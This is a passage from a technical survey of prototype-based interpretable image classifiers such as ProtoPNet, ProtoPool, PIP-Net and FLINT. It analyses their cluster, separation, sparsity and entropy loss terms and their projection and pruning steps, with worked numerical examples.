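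The evidence comes from one small dataset, and Li and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, without measuring realism or counting duplicates. The direction of both effects follows from the formulas, but their size on other data is unknown.

Training can also lower both terms just by shrinking the latent space, because the encoder sets its scale. If training halves every code and every prototype, both terms fall to a quarter, and the linear layer can produce the same class scores by multiplying its weights by four. Something like this may have happened with the digits. The prototypes start at random positions in a 40-dimensional unit cube, where two random points have an average squared distance of about 6.7. After training, the squared distances from the handwritten 6 described earlier to the 15 prototypes were at most 1.69. Classification and reconstruction may also have contributed to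 the contraction.

Neither term uses labels, so nothing assigns a prototype to one class. One of the digit prototypes looks like a 2, but its weights towards 7 and 8 are stronger than towards 2. Li and colleagues interpret it as shared by the three digits, because it would resemble a 7 if its tail were removed and an 8 if two of its ends were joined. This is plausible, but a user who sees only the picture would not guess it.

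### ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms

Chen and colleagues give each class its own prototypes, which allows the loss to treat a match with the right class differently from a match with a wrong one. Write $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes of the true class of image $x_i$, and let $z$ run over the patch vectors of that image. The two terms are

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p_j\|_2^2$$

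$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\|z-p_j\|_2^2$$

The inner minimum finds the image patch closest to a given prototype. The outer minimum then picks the prototype with the smallest such distance, from the image's own class in the cluster term and from all other classes in the separation term. Each image therefore contributes one patch–prototype pair to each term. The separation term has a minus sign, so training increases the distance in that term.

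Suppose class A has one prototype at (0.2, 0.2) and class B has one at (0.8, 0.2). An image of class A has two patches, at (0.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2).

| | Squared distance to prototype A | Squared distance to prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (0.4, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Patch (0.7, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The cluster term is the smaller number in the first column, 0.04. The separation term is the negative of the smaller number in the second column, which gives −0.01. With weights of 0.8 and 0.08 respectively, the two terms add 0.032 − 0.0008 = 0.0312 to the loss.

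The cluster term moves only the first patch and prototype A, pulling them together. The separation term moves only the second patch and prototype B, pushing the patch left and B right, away from each other. The cluster term's gradient on its patch is 20 times as large as the separation term's, because its weight is 10 times as large and its distance is twice as large. In a real network, the two patches do not move independently, because the same encoder weights produce both.

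The inner minimum makes the cluster term suitable for parts, because only one patch of an image has to match a prototype of the image's class well. An average over all patches would also pull the bark and sky in a photograph of a woodpecker towards woodpecker prototypes.

The minimum is stricter in the separation term, because if the closest wrong-class pair is far apart, every other wrong-class pair is at least as far apart. A woodpecker prototype that represents sky would be close to a patch in many photographs of other species, so the term pushes it away from sky. Chen and colleagues still found prototypes, mostly of background, whose nearest training patches came from several classes, and they describe an automatic way to prune these from the trained network.

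Cross-entropy also helps separate the classes. While the encoder and prototypes train, the linear layer keeps a weight of −0.5 between each prototype and every class but its own, so a woodpecker patch near a sparrow prototype also lowers the woodpecker score.

### Limits on the separation term

The separation term keeps lowering the loss as a pair moves farther apart, without limit. A pair at distance 100 lowers the loss far more than a pair at distance 2, although the extra distance barely improves classification.

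The danger is that stretching the whole latent space can lower the loss. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.01 in the cluster term and 0.25 in the separation term. With weights of 0.8 and 0.08, the two terms add 0.008 − 0.02 = −0.012 to the loss. If the encoder outputs and the prototypes double in scale, every squared distance quadruples and the sum falls to −0.048. Further stretching keeps lowering the sum because it is already negative.

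This gives a reason for the small weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.08, the sum turns negative only when the wrong-class squared distance is more than ten times the own-class squared distance. With equal weights, it would turn negative as soon as images were closer to their own prototypes than to others, which is what training is supposed to produce.

ProtoPNet also limits the scale directly. The last layer of its encoder applies a sigmoid, which keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1, so the squared distance between two patches with 128 coordinates is at most 128. This eventually stops the stretching, but the limit is loose. A squared distance of 128 with a weight of 0.08 would lower the loss by 10.2, while an image whose true class gets a probability of only 0.01 raises the loss by 4.6.

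Vectors of fixed length give a tighter limit. Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, place all patch vectors and prototypes on a sphere. When both vectors have length one and $\theta$ is the angle between them,

$$\|z-p\|_2^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

The squared distance then depends only on the angle and cannot exceed 4, so a separation term with weight 0.08 can lower the loss by at most 0.32. The network cannot stretch the feature space, nor can it contract it as Li and colleagues' terms allow. Donnelly and colleagues also inflate the similarities to wrong-class prototypes during training by subtracting a margin from the angle, so the network has to widen the real angle to compensate. The margin acts through the cross-entropy, so its effect fades once the network classifies an image confidently.

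In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues found for five architectures that cosine similarity, the $\cos\theta$ in this formula, also tends to make prototype networks more accurate. Their *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) checks whether the cluster and separation terms bring images closer to prototypes of their own class than to those of other classes. At the first projection, it divides the images' similarity to own-class prototypes by their similarity to other-class prototypes, so a ratio above 1 means that the own-class prototypes are closer. With ordinary distance, the ratio was often between 0.5 and 0.7, so the prototypes of other classes were closer despite both terms. With cosine similarity, it was close to 1 for every learning rate and latent dimension tested.

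The test is hard to pass because on the bird photographs one correct class competes with 199 others, and because it evaluates the model early in training. Still, the two loss terms don't guarantee well-separated classes.

One argument against pushing all prototypes far apart is that similar species differ in small details, and the examples that define the boundary between them are the ones that look most alike. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) therefore trains two sets of prototypes. The "trivial" prototypes of different classes lie far apart, as in ProtoPNet, and tend to show obvious features. The "support" prototypes lie close to the boundary between classes. The final score combines both sets. The term "support" comes from support vector machines, older classifiers that place the boundary using only the training examples nearest to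 it. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) points out that every class must have the same number of prototypes of each kind, which may not suit a dataset with some very rare classes.

### Projection

ProtoPNet has no term like $R_1$. Projection fills that role by placing each prototype exactly on a real patch. The cluster term resembles $R_2$ because it requires every image to have a prototype nearby, and it has no effect on a prototype that is never the closest.

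For a prototype of class $k$, projection works as follows:

1. Pass every training image of class $k$ through the encoder and keep all the patch vectors. With a 7 × 7 grid, 30 photographs give 1,470 of them.
2. Compute the distance from the prototype to each patch vector.
3. Overwrite the prototype with the closest one.
4. Record which image the patch came from, so that a user can see it.

Chen and colleagues choose which region to show by computing the prototype's similarity to every patch of its source image. They enlarge the resulting 7 × 7 map to the size of the image and show the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

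In the example above, suppose another image of class A has a patch at (0.25, 0.2), closer to prototype A than any other patch. Projection moves the prototype from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.2). Its distance to the patch at (0.4, 0.2) falls from 0.2 to 0.15, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that patch's similarity score rises from 3.03 to 3.45. The score would fall for a patch on the other side of the prototype.

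Projection can change every class score without any training step that takes the classification into account. Chen and colleagues then retrain the linear layer, which can repair some of the damage, and they can also repeat the whole cycle.

Willard and colleagues note that early projections may lower accuracy, and that this effect settles over time. An ordinary stopping rule, which ends training when accuracy stops rising, could therefore end it too early. To avoid this, they record validation accuracy just before and just after each projection, and stop when neither has improved over three projections. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) avoids projection altogether because of these abrupt changes, and links prototypes to image patches in another way.

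### A guarantee for confident predictions

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when projection leaves a prediction unchanged. It concerns a single image that the network classifies correctly before projection, and it assumes the following:

- Every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
- The linear layer gives a prototype a weight of 1 towards its own class and 0 towards every other class.
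- For each prototype, the closest patch of the image is the same before and after projection.
- No prototype moves far, compared with its distance to that closest patch.
- The prototypes of the true class are fairly close to the image to begin with.

A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the last two limits. For example, with $\delta=0.44$, a prototype may move by about a fifth of its distance to the image's closest patch (slightly less for prototypes of the wrong classes), and each prototype of the true class must lie within 0.75 of that patch.

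Under these assumptions, the score of the true class falls by at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the true class leads by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ before projection, it still wins afterwards.

The required lead is large. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must exceed 20 log 2, or 13.9, however little the prototypes move. Since softmax turns a difference in scores into a ratio of probabilities, the true class must be about a million times as probable as the runner-up. With $\delta=0.44$ the required lead is 16.2, or about ten million to one. Scores that sum ten similarities can differ by this much, but the theorem does not cover less certain predictions, which are the most likely to change. Many of those will also keep their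 label, since the bound is computed for the worst case for every prototype at once.

The assumption about the linear layer also does not hold in practice at the first projection, when the weights towards other classes are still −0.5 because the L1 penalty applies only in the next stage.

The theorem is more useful for showing why the cluster term matters. If a prototype is the closest one of its class for at least one training image, projection cannot move it farther than its distance to that image's closest patch. The cluster term averages the squares of these distances, so a low value implies that most such prototypes move little, which makes the theorem's conditions more likely to hold. Chen and colleagues write that optimising the cluster term assures small moves. This seems too strong, because a class has ten prototypes and some may never be the closest to any image, in which case the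 cluster term does not limit how far they move.

### Duplicates and mixed prototypes

The cluster term is low as long as each image has one patch near one prototype of its class. If every woodpecker photograph shows a similar head, a single head prototype can bring the term close to zero for the whole class. The other nine prototypes can then be copies of it without increasing the term. In the numerical example, adding a second class A prototype at (0.2, 0.2) would leave the cluster term at 0.04.

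Li and colleagues' $R_2$ discourages duplicate prototypes more than the cluster term does, although the two formulas look similar. Their model represents each image as one vector, and 11 prototypes have to cover every angle, so a duplicate leaves some other group of images far from any prototype. The cluster term is easier to satisfy because only the best-fitting of an image's 49 patches has to be close to a prototype.

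The term also does not separate duplicate prototypes once they exist. *DDCL* (2026), which studies clustering without labels, proves that two prototypes at the same point receive gradients in the same direction under a loss of this type, so they move together. Designers who want distinct prototypes therefore add another penalty, as *ProtoMask* (2025) does for prototypes of the same class.

Projection can turn near copies into exact ones, because several prototypes may have the same closest patch. Moffett and colleagues' appendix reports how many distinct prototypes remained after projection in the most accurate tenth of their networks. For ProtoPNet on the bird photographs, with three different encoders:

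| Encoder | Ordinary distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 64.8% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.3% | 29.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.8% | 39.0% |

A network that starts with 2,000 prototypes may therefore end with about 600, so the number a designer sets is only an upper limit. Exact copies do little harm to an explanation, since merging them and adding their weights shortens it. Near copies that project to neighbouring patches are worse, because they stay in the list as separate reasons, and this count does not treat them as duplicates.

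The opposite failure is a prototype that stands for two different things. *PIP-Net* (2023) gives the example of cartoon scenes in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad if there is neither. An easily understood network would learn separate prototypes for the sun and the dog. But the cluster term uses only the class label, so the encoder can lower it by mapping both to the same point, next to a single "happy" prototype. After projection, the user might see a picture of the sun for this prototype, and the network would give a scene with a dog a high similarity score to it.

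### Several labels, uncertain labels and separate channels

The original terms assume that each image has a single, certain label. When an image can have several labels, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) computes the cluster and separation terms for each of the image's classes and averages them.

Uncertain labels require a larger change. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, look for brief electrical discharges that indicate epilepsy in recordings of brain activity. Eight experts labelled each recording and disagreed on 81% of them, so the label $y_i$ is the share of experts who saw a discharge. Their network replaces distance with a similarity $g_j$, which combines cosine similarity in the latent space with three comparisons of the raw signals. For a batch of $B$ recordings, the terms are

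$$\mathrm{Clst}=-\frac1B\sum_i y_i\max_{j:\,c_j=y_i} g_j(x_i),\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=\frac1B\sum_i |c_{j^*}-y_i|\;g_{j^*}(x_i)$$

Here $c_j$ is the class value of prototype $j$, and $j^*$ is the most similar prototype whose class value differs from the label. The signs are the reverse of ProtoPNet's because high similarity corresponds to short distance.

The factor $|c_{j^*}-y_i|$ makes the separation penalty smaller when the prototype's class value is close to the recording's label. Suppose six of the eight experts saw a discharge, so the label is 0.75, and the most similar prototype from another class has a similarity of 0.8. If that prototype's class value is 1, it adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the recording's separation term. If the value is 0, it adds 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The factor $y_i$ in the cluster term is zero for a recording in which no expert saw a discharge, so the term never pulls that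 recording towards any prototype.

After training, Tang and colleagues discard the prototypes, compare a new recording with every training recording, and average the labels of the ten most similar. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 81.2%, and the predictions explained 53% of the variation in expert votes, up from 21%. Five specialists also ranked the matches that different methods found for 100 recordings. They ranked the final version's match first in 47% of cases, the prototype version's match first in 5%, and a random recording with the same label first in 10%.

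Both versions use the same latent space, so the cluster and separation terms seem to have shaped it reasonably well. The poor matches probably came from having too few prototypes to represent such varied signals.

Some data have several channels that measure different things, such as wind and cloud cover. A ProtoPNet prototype combines all channels in one vector, so it matches an input closely only if every channel fits. In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen give each channel its own prototypes, its own cluster, separation and diversity terms, and its own projection. The prototypes that explain a single prediction can therefore come from different training examples. One encoder processes the channels one at a time.

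They first tested this on artificial images with three channels, each containing a handwritten digit. The first channel shows a random digit unrelated to the label. The second shows an even digit and the third an odd one, both on the same side of the image. The label is the even digit if they are on the right and the odd digit if they are on the left. The network with separate prototypes reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a standard network and 68.5% for a prototype network with joint channels.

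The irrelevant digits explain the last result. An image with the label 2 can have any of ten digits in the first channel and any of five in the third, so there are 50 combinations. A few joint prototypes per class cannot lie close to all of them, whereas a separate prototype for the second channel only has to match the 2. Narayanan and Bergen designed the task so that the channels matter separately, and they expected the joint network to do worse. The gap is therefore weak evidence about data whose channels belong together.

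Separate terms also apply to channels that carry no information about the class. In the first channel, the same digits appear in every class, so a prototype that is close to images of its own class is equally close to images of the others, and the cluster and separation terms conflict. The linear layer reduced the effect of this conflict by giving most prototypes from that channel a weight near zero.

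## Conciseness: sparsity and entropy penalties that shorten an explanation

A prototype whose last-layer weights are all near zero, like most prototypes for the irrelevant digit, has almost no effect on any prediction, so a user can ignore it. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* applies an L1 penalty to these weights in the last training stage so that fewer prototypes contribute to a classification. Other methods also shorten explanations, but some reduce something other than the number of contributing prototypes.

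*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* measures conciseness in three ways. Global size is the number of prototypes with at least one non-zero weight. Sparsity is the share of last-layer weights that are practically zero. Local size is the number of prototypes whose normalised similarity to one input exceeds 0.1. Explanations are more concise when both sizes are small and sparsity is high.

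| What is few | Measure | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in the model | Global size | Fixed budget; pruning; sharing between classes |
| Non-zero weights in the last layer | Sparsity | L1 penalty on the weights; PIP-Net's output function |
| Prototypes or attributes active for one input | Local size; FLINT's conciseness measure | L1 or entropy penalty on the activations |

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. *PIP-Net* reports these counts for the photographs of 200 bird species:

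| Network | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 400 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 |
| PIP-Net | 495 | 10 |

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, so each prediction uses only the prototypes on one path. PIP-Net has more than twice as many prototypes as ProtoPool but uses far fewer for each prediction.

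The last column makes ProtoPNet look somewhat worse than it is. ProtoPNet's similarity score is always above zero, so all 2,000 prototypes count as used. PIP-Net's count includes only prototypes that score above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 contributions are tiny, and a similar cut-off would remove them.

### Fewer prototypes: budgets, pruning and sharing

The simplest way to limit the length of an explanation is to fix the number of prototypes. Chen and colleagues allow ten per class, so the total grows in proportion to the number of classes, even when many classes share the same visible features. Two species with yellow feathers each need their own yellow prototype, and the separation term pushes these prototypes apart in the latent space.

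Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, merge such prototypes after training. Distance in the latent space is a poor guide to which ones to merge, because of the separation term. They instead call two prototypes similar if they give similar scores to the training images:

$$d(p,\tilde p)=\frac{1}{\sum_{x}\big(s_p(x)-s_{\tilde p}(x)\big)^2}$$

Here $s_p(x)$ is the similarity score of prototype $p$ for image $x$. Suppose one prototype's scores for three images are 3.0, 0.5 and 2.0, and another's are 2.8, 0.6 and 2.1. The squared differences add up to 0.06, so the similarity between the two prototypes is about 17, regardless of where their vectors lie.

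Each pruning step selects the most similar pairs of prototypes, deletes one prototype from each pair and adds its last-layer weights to those of the other. The remaining prototype then serves both classes. The last layer is then briefly retrained. In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 species were merged into one prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

To see whether it helps to start with many prototypes, Rymarczyk and colleagues compared three ways of reaching the same final number on the bird photographs:

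| Training | 400 prototypes, ResNet-34 | 1,000 prototypes, ResNet-152 | 600 prototypes, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at first, then merging | 74.7% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPNet with the final number from the start | 72.6% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All classes share all prototypes from the start | 68.3% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

Merging outperformed the small ProtoPNet each time, by two to six percentage points. With a fourth encoder, DenseNet-121, the lead was 28 points, but the small ProtoPNet reached only 46.2%, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of size.

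Merging pairs at random also worked surprisingly well, even after half the prototypes were gone. This suggests that many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are redundant, and that the choice of pairs matters mainly when few remain. Accuracy drops sharply at that point for every method, and Rymarczyk and colleagues advise watching validation accuracy to find where the drop begins. In their tests, ProtoPNet's own pruning step could remove at most 30% of the prototypes.

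They also prove that, as with projection, confident predictions do not change if the merged prototypes are close enough in the latent space. The lead a prediction needs now depends on how many of a class's prototypes merge, so it can be much smaller than the 13.9 needed for projecting ten prototypes. However, the method's main purpose is to merge prototypes that are not close in that space, and the theorem does not cover those merges.

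Prototypes can also be shared from the start of training. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which gives each class up to ten slots and assigns each slot one prototype from a common pool. With 202 prototypes for about 2,000 slots, each prototype fills about ten slots on average.

Picking is a discrete choice, which gradient descent cannot train directly. A slot therefore stores a number $q_i$ for each prototype and turns these numbers into probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax:

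$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((q_i+\xi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((q_m+\xi_m)/\tau\big)}$$

The $\xi_i$ are random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. Without the noise, the numbers (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0 at temperature 0.2. At the start of training, every prototype has a probability of about 0.005 in each slot, and by the end, one prototype in each slot has a probability close to 1. An extra penalty keeps the slots of one class from all being assigned the same prototype.

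With the ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on the bird dataset with 202 prototypes. ProtoPNet reached 79.5% with the 1,655 prototypes left after pruning, and ProtoPShare reached 74.7% with 400. TesNet, a variant with 2,000 prototypes, scored highest, at 82.7%. ProtoPool also uses a new similarity score, which subtracts an image's average similarity from its maximum, so sharing alone may not explain its lead over ProtoPShare.

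Having fewer prototypes does not always make an explanation easier to read. *PIP-Net* measures purity, which is how often the ten image patches that best match a prototype show the same body part. With ResNet encoders, purity on test images was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.43 for ProtoPShare, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. Among these models, those with fewer prototypes generally had lower purity, as one would expect if each prototype in a small set has to cover several things. But PIP-Net reached 0.65 with 731 prototypes, so the number of prototypes alone does not determine purity.

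### L1 on last-layer weights

In the final stage of ProtoPNet's training, Chen and colleagues minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}+\lambda\sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j\notin P_k}|w_{kj}|$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from prototype $j$ to class $k$, and the sum leaves out each prototype's weight towards its own class. With the rest of the network frozen, this problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima.

A weight $w_{kj}$ stays at zero if the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to it, measured at zero, is no larger than $\lambda$ in size. This slope is the average over the training images of $s_j(\hat y_k-y_k)$, where $s_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$, $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for images of class $k$ and 0 for others. The weight is therefore nonzero only if the prototype's similarity is associated with errors on class $k$ strongly enough to outweigh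 the penalty.

Chen and colleagues want these zeros because a negative weight represents reasoning like "this bird is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker". *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* measures such reasoning by dividing the number of negative weights by the number of positive ones. When ProtoPNet starts training on 200 species, each prototype has one positive weight and 199 negative ones, so the ratio is 199. If the penalty removes every negative weight, the ratio falls to 0, and each class score depends on ten similarities instead of 2,000.

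The penalty does not remove prototypes, though. It does not apply to the weight between a prototype and its own class, so every prototype keeps at least that weight. In the *ProtoMask* experiments, all the tested networks had a sparsity above 99%, but only PIP-Net reduced the number of prototypes in use.

A last-layer sparsity of 99% reflects the large number of classes more than the length of an explanation. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the last layer has 400,000 weights. If each prototype has a single non-zero weight, the sparsity is 99.5%, even though all 2,000 prototypes are still in the model.

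*Tell me why* (2025) has a penalty that does aim to prune prototypes, based on the Hoyer-Square measure. For a vector $r$ this is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j|r_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}$$

This measure equals 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (3, 0, 0, 0) or (6, 0, 0, 0), so it roughly counts the entries that matter, whatever their scale. L1 penalizes (6, 0, 0, 0) more than (1, 1, 1, 1), because its entries sum to 6 rather than 4.

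The L1 norm can also limit the inputs that a prototype uses. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* applies it to masks that select the patient measurements for each part. A part that uses three blood values is easier to read than one that uses thirty, even if the number of parts stays the same.

### PIP-Net's output function

PIP-Net gets sparse weights without a sparsity term in its loss, by changing how it converts class scores to probabilities during training. Its last-layer weights cannot be negative, so an unneeded weight adds evidence for a wrong class.

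*PIP-Net* points out that ordinary softmax does little to remove such evidence. Suppose three classes have scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, and the second is correct. Softmax gives it a probability of 0.983, so the loss is already close to zero and training barely lowers the other two scores.

During training PIP-Net therefore replaces each score $a$ by $\log(a^2+1)$ before softmax. The exponential in softmax cancels the logarithm, which leaves

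$$\hat y_k=\frac{a_k^2+1}{\sum_{k'}(a_{k'}^2+1)}$$

The correct class now gets a probability of only 0.85. Lowering the third score reduces the loss at a rate of 0.082, while raising the correct score reduces it at a rate of 0.046. With ordinary softmax the rates are 0.012 and 0.017, so raising the correct score reduces the loss faster. The new function therefore favours removing wrong evidence over adding right evidence.

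On the bird images, PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt encoder started with 768 prototypes and ended up using 495. In its classification layer, 99.3% of the weights were zero, which left about 1,100 non-zero weights, or five to six per class. On average, ten prototypes were active per photograph, and four of those were relevant to the predicted class.

The pressure on a wrong score is proportional to the score, so it fades as the score approaches zero, whereas L1's pressure stays constant. The formula alone therefore does not explain why so many weights reach exactly zero. Perhaps the optimiser's steps would push those weights below zero, and the ban on negative weights stops them at zero.

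### How FLINT measures conciseness

FLINT has 24 attributes for the QuickDraw sketches and 180 for the 200 bird species, but an explanation lists only the relevant ones. Parekh and colleagues measure its length by counting the attributes whose relevance exceeds a threshold:

$$\mathrm{CNS}(x)=\big|\{\,j:\ |r_{j}(x)|>1/\tau\,\}\big|$$

Here $r_j(x)$ is the attribute's contribution relative to the largest one, and $\tau$ is a number above 1. The count is averaged over the test set and plotted for a range of thresholds. A lower average means a shorter explanation.

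The dog drawing from earlier had relevances of 1, 0.07 and −0.1. Its count is 1 at a threshold of 0.2 and 3 at a threshold of 0.05. The count is never below 1, because the largest contribution always has relevance 1 or −1.

The measure ignores overall scale and includes the last-layer weights, so an attribute with a high score but no weight towards the predicted class does not count. FLINT's training terms act only on the attribute scores, so they lower this count indirectly.

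### FLINT's entropy and L1 terms

Parekh and colleagues combine conciseness and diversity in one expression:

$$\mathcal L_{cd}=-\mathcal E(\bar\Phi)+\sum_x\mathcal E\big(\Phi(x)\big)+\eta\sum_x\|\Phi(x)\|_1,\qquad \bar\Phi=\frac1n\sum_x\Phi(x)$$

$\mathcal E$ is the softmax entropy and $\eta$ sets the strength of the L1 term. The middle term is low when each input has one dominant attribute. The first term is low when the average scores over a batch are even across attributes, so that different inputs use different attributes.

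With four attributes and natural logarithms, the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) have the maximum entropy, 1.39. The scores (3, 0, 0, 0) have an entropy of 0.53, and the scores (6, 0, 0, 0) have an entropy of 0.05. The last two both describe an input with one active attribute, so doubling the score reduces the entropy to about a tenth without shortening the explanation.

Training can therefore lower the entropy term just by enlarging the scores. Parekh and colleagues found that this often led to poor optimisation, so the L1 term is included to keep the scores from growing this way.

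The incentive to raise the scores grows with the size of the dictionary, because softmax gives some probability to every inactive attribute. With 36 attributes, as FLINT has for CIFAR-10, one score of 3 and 35 zeros give an entropy of 2.92, not far below the maximum of 3.58. The nonzero score must reach 8 for the entropy to fall to 0.10.

The slope of the entropy shows how it differs from L1. For a score vector $v$ with softmax probabilities $q_j$,

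$$\frac{\partial\mathcal E}{\partial v_j}=-q_j\,(v_j-\bar v),\qquad \bar v=\sum_i q_i v_i$$

Gradient descent on the entropy term raises scores above the weighted average $\bar v$ and lowers those below it. For the scores (3, 1, 0, 0), the average is 2.54, so the entropy term pushes the 3 up and the 1 down, whereas L1 pushes both down equally hard. L1 also gives (2, 2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0) the same penalty of 4, while their entropies are 1.06 and 0.26.

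L1 is strong enough to stop the growth in FLINT. On handwritten digits, with 25 attributes and an $\eta$ of 0.5, L1's downward push on a lone active attribute balances the upward push at a score of about 5.3. On CIFAR-10, where $\eta$ is 1, and QuickDraw, where it is 3, L1's push is stronger at every score, so attributes stay active only because of the agreement and reconstruction terms.

### The batch term and mutual information

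The entropy terms come from work on image search. *SUBIC* (Jain, Zepeda and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to turn each image into a short code of blocks, each with exactly one active position. Training minimises the average entropy of the blocks, so that one position dominates in each, and maximises the entropy of the block averaged over a batch, so that the network uses all positions.

Together these two terms have a meaning in information theory. Suppose we pick one attribute at random for an input $x$, with the softmax probabilities $q(x)$. The mutual information between the input and the picked index $A$ measures how much the index tells us about which input it came from. Writing $H$ for the entropy of a set of probabilities, it is

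$$I(X;A)=H\Big(\frac1n\sum_x q(x)\Big)-\frac1n\sum_x H\big(q(x)\big)$$

With a single block and equal weights, the loss terms of Jain and colleagues equal the negative of this quantity, estimated on a batch and multiplied by a constant, so minimising them makes the index as informative as possible.

FLINT's version is similar, but Parekh and colleagues average the raw scores before applying softmax. Jain and colleagues apply softmax to each input and then average the probabilities. The table compares the two versions for pairs of inputs with four attributes.

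| Scores of the two inputs | Entropy of each input | Entropy of the average, FLINT | Entropy of the average, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0.53 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Both versions favour inputs that use different attributes. In the last row, the mutual information between the index and the input is 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67, just under its maximum for two inputs, log 2 ≈ 0.69. FLINT's difference is 0.83, which exceeds this maximum, so it cannot be a mutual information.

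The order of averaging and softmax matters more when there are many attributes. Suppose there are 24 attributes and ten equally common classes. Each class activates a different attribute at a score of 6, and the other 14 attributes always score 0. Each of the ten active attributes then has an average score of only 0.6, so softmax gives all 24 nearly equal probabilities. FLINT's batch entropy is 3.13, or 99% of its maximum, even though more than half of the attributes are unused. Applying softmax first and then averaging the probabilities gives 2.46, or 77%. FLINT's term therefore does little to prevent unused attributes once scores are sparse.

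The two entropy terms may also differ greatly in weight. The formula printed in Parekh and colleagues' paper sums the per-input entropies but includes the batch entropy only once, so in a batch of 64 images the batch term would count about as much as the entropy of a single image. Jain and colleagues average the per-input entropies instead, which puts both terms on the same scale. Anyone reimplementing FLINT can check the released code to see which weighting it uses.

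Growing scores are also less of a problem for Jain and colleagues, because their code is the softmax output. At search time they replace it with an exact one-hot vector, so they want the scores far apart. In FLINT, the raw scores go to the linear layer and the decoder, where their size matters.

Maximising a batch entropy assumes that all attributes should be about equally common. *PIP-Net* rejects this, since some patterns, such as sky, naturally appear more often than others. Its loss asks only that every prototype appear somewhere in the batch:

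$$\mathcal L_T=-\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{x}p_j(x)\Big)+\varepsilon\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the number of prototypes and $p_j(x)$ is the presence of prototype $j$ in image $x$, between 0 and 1. Tanh rises quickly to 1 and then stays flat. A prototype with a total presence of 3 in the batch gives 0.995 and one with a total of 60 gives 1, so they contribute almost equally to the loss. A prototype that never appears gives 0, which makes the logarithm a very large negative number.

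*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to models that reason over learned concepts, discusses batch-entropy maximisation as a remedy for networks that reach correct labels through wrong concepts. It notes that the method spreads predictions over the concepts without ensuring that the predicted concepts match the true ones, and that no formal result shows it reduces such errors.

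### Entropy against L1 on QuickDraw

Parekh and colleagues tested whether adding the entropy terms makes explanations more concise than L1 alone. They trained FLINT on ten classes of QuickDraw sketches at several strengths of L1, with and without the entropy terms. Explanations contained close to one attribute fewer with the entropy terms.

One attribute is a large share of an explanation that contains only two or three. L1 alone does worse, and the slopes above suggest that this is because it lowers strong and weak attributes alike. Strong L1 alone is a poor substitute because it makes the interpreter agree with the predictor less often.

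The comparison seems to switch both entropy terms on or off together, so it does not isolate the effect of the per-input term. Results also vary between training runs. On CIFAR-10, when Parekh and colleagues changed only the epoch at which they introduced the losses, the average count at a threshold of 0.2 ranged from 1.9 to 2.6 for all starts up to epoch 14 of 25. The QuickDraw result averages three models per setting, which reduces this noise but does not remove it.

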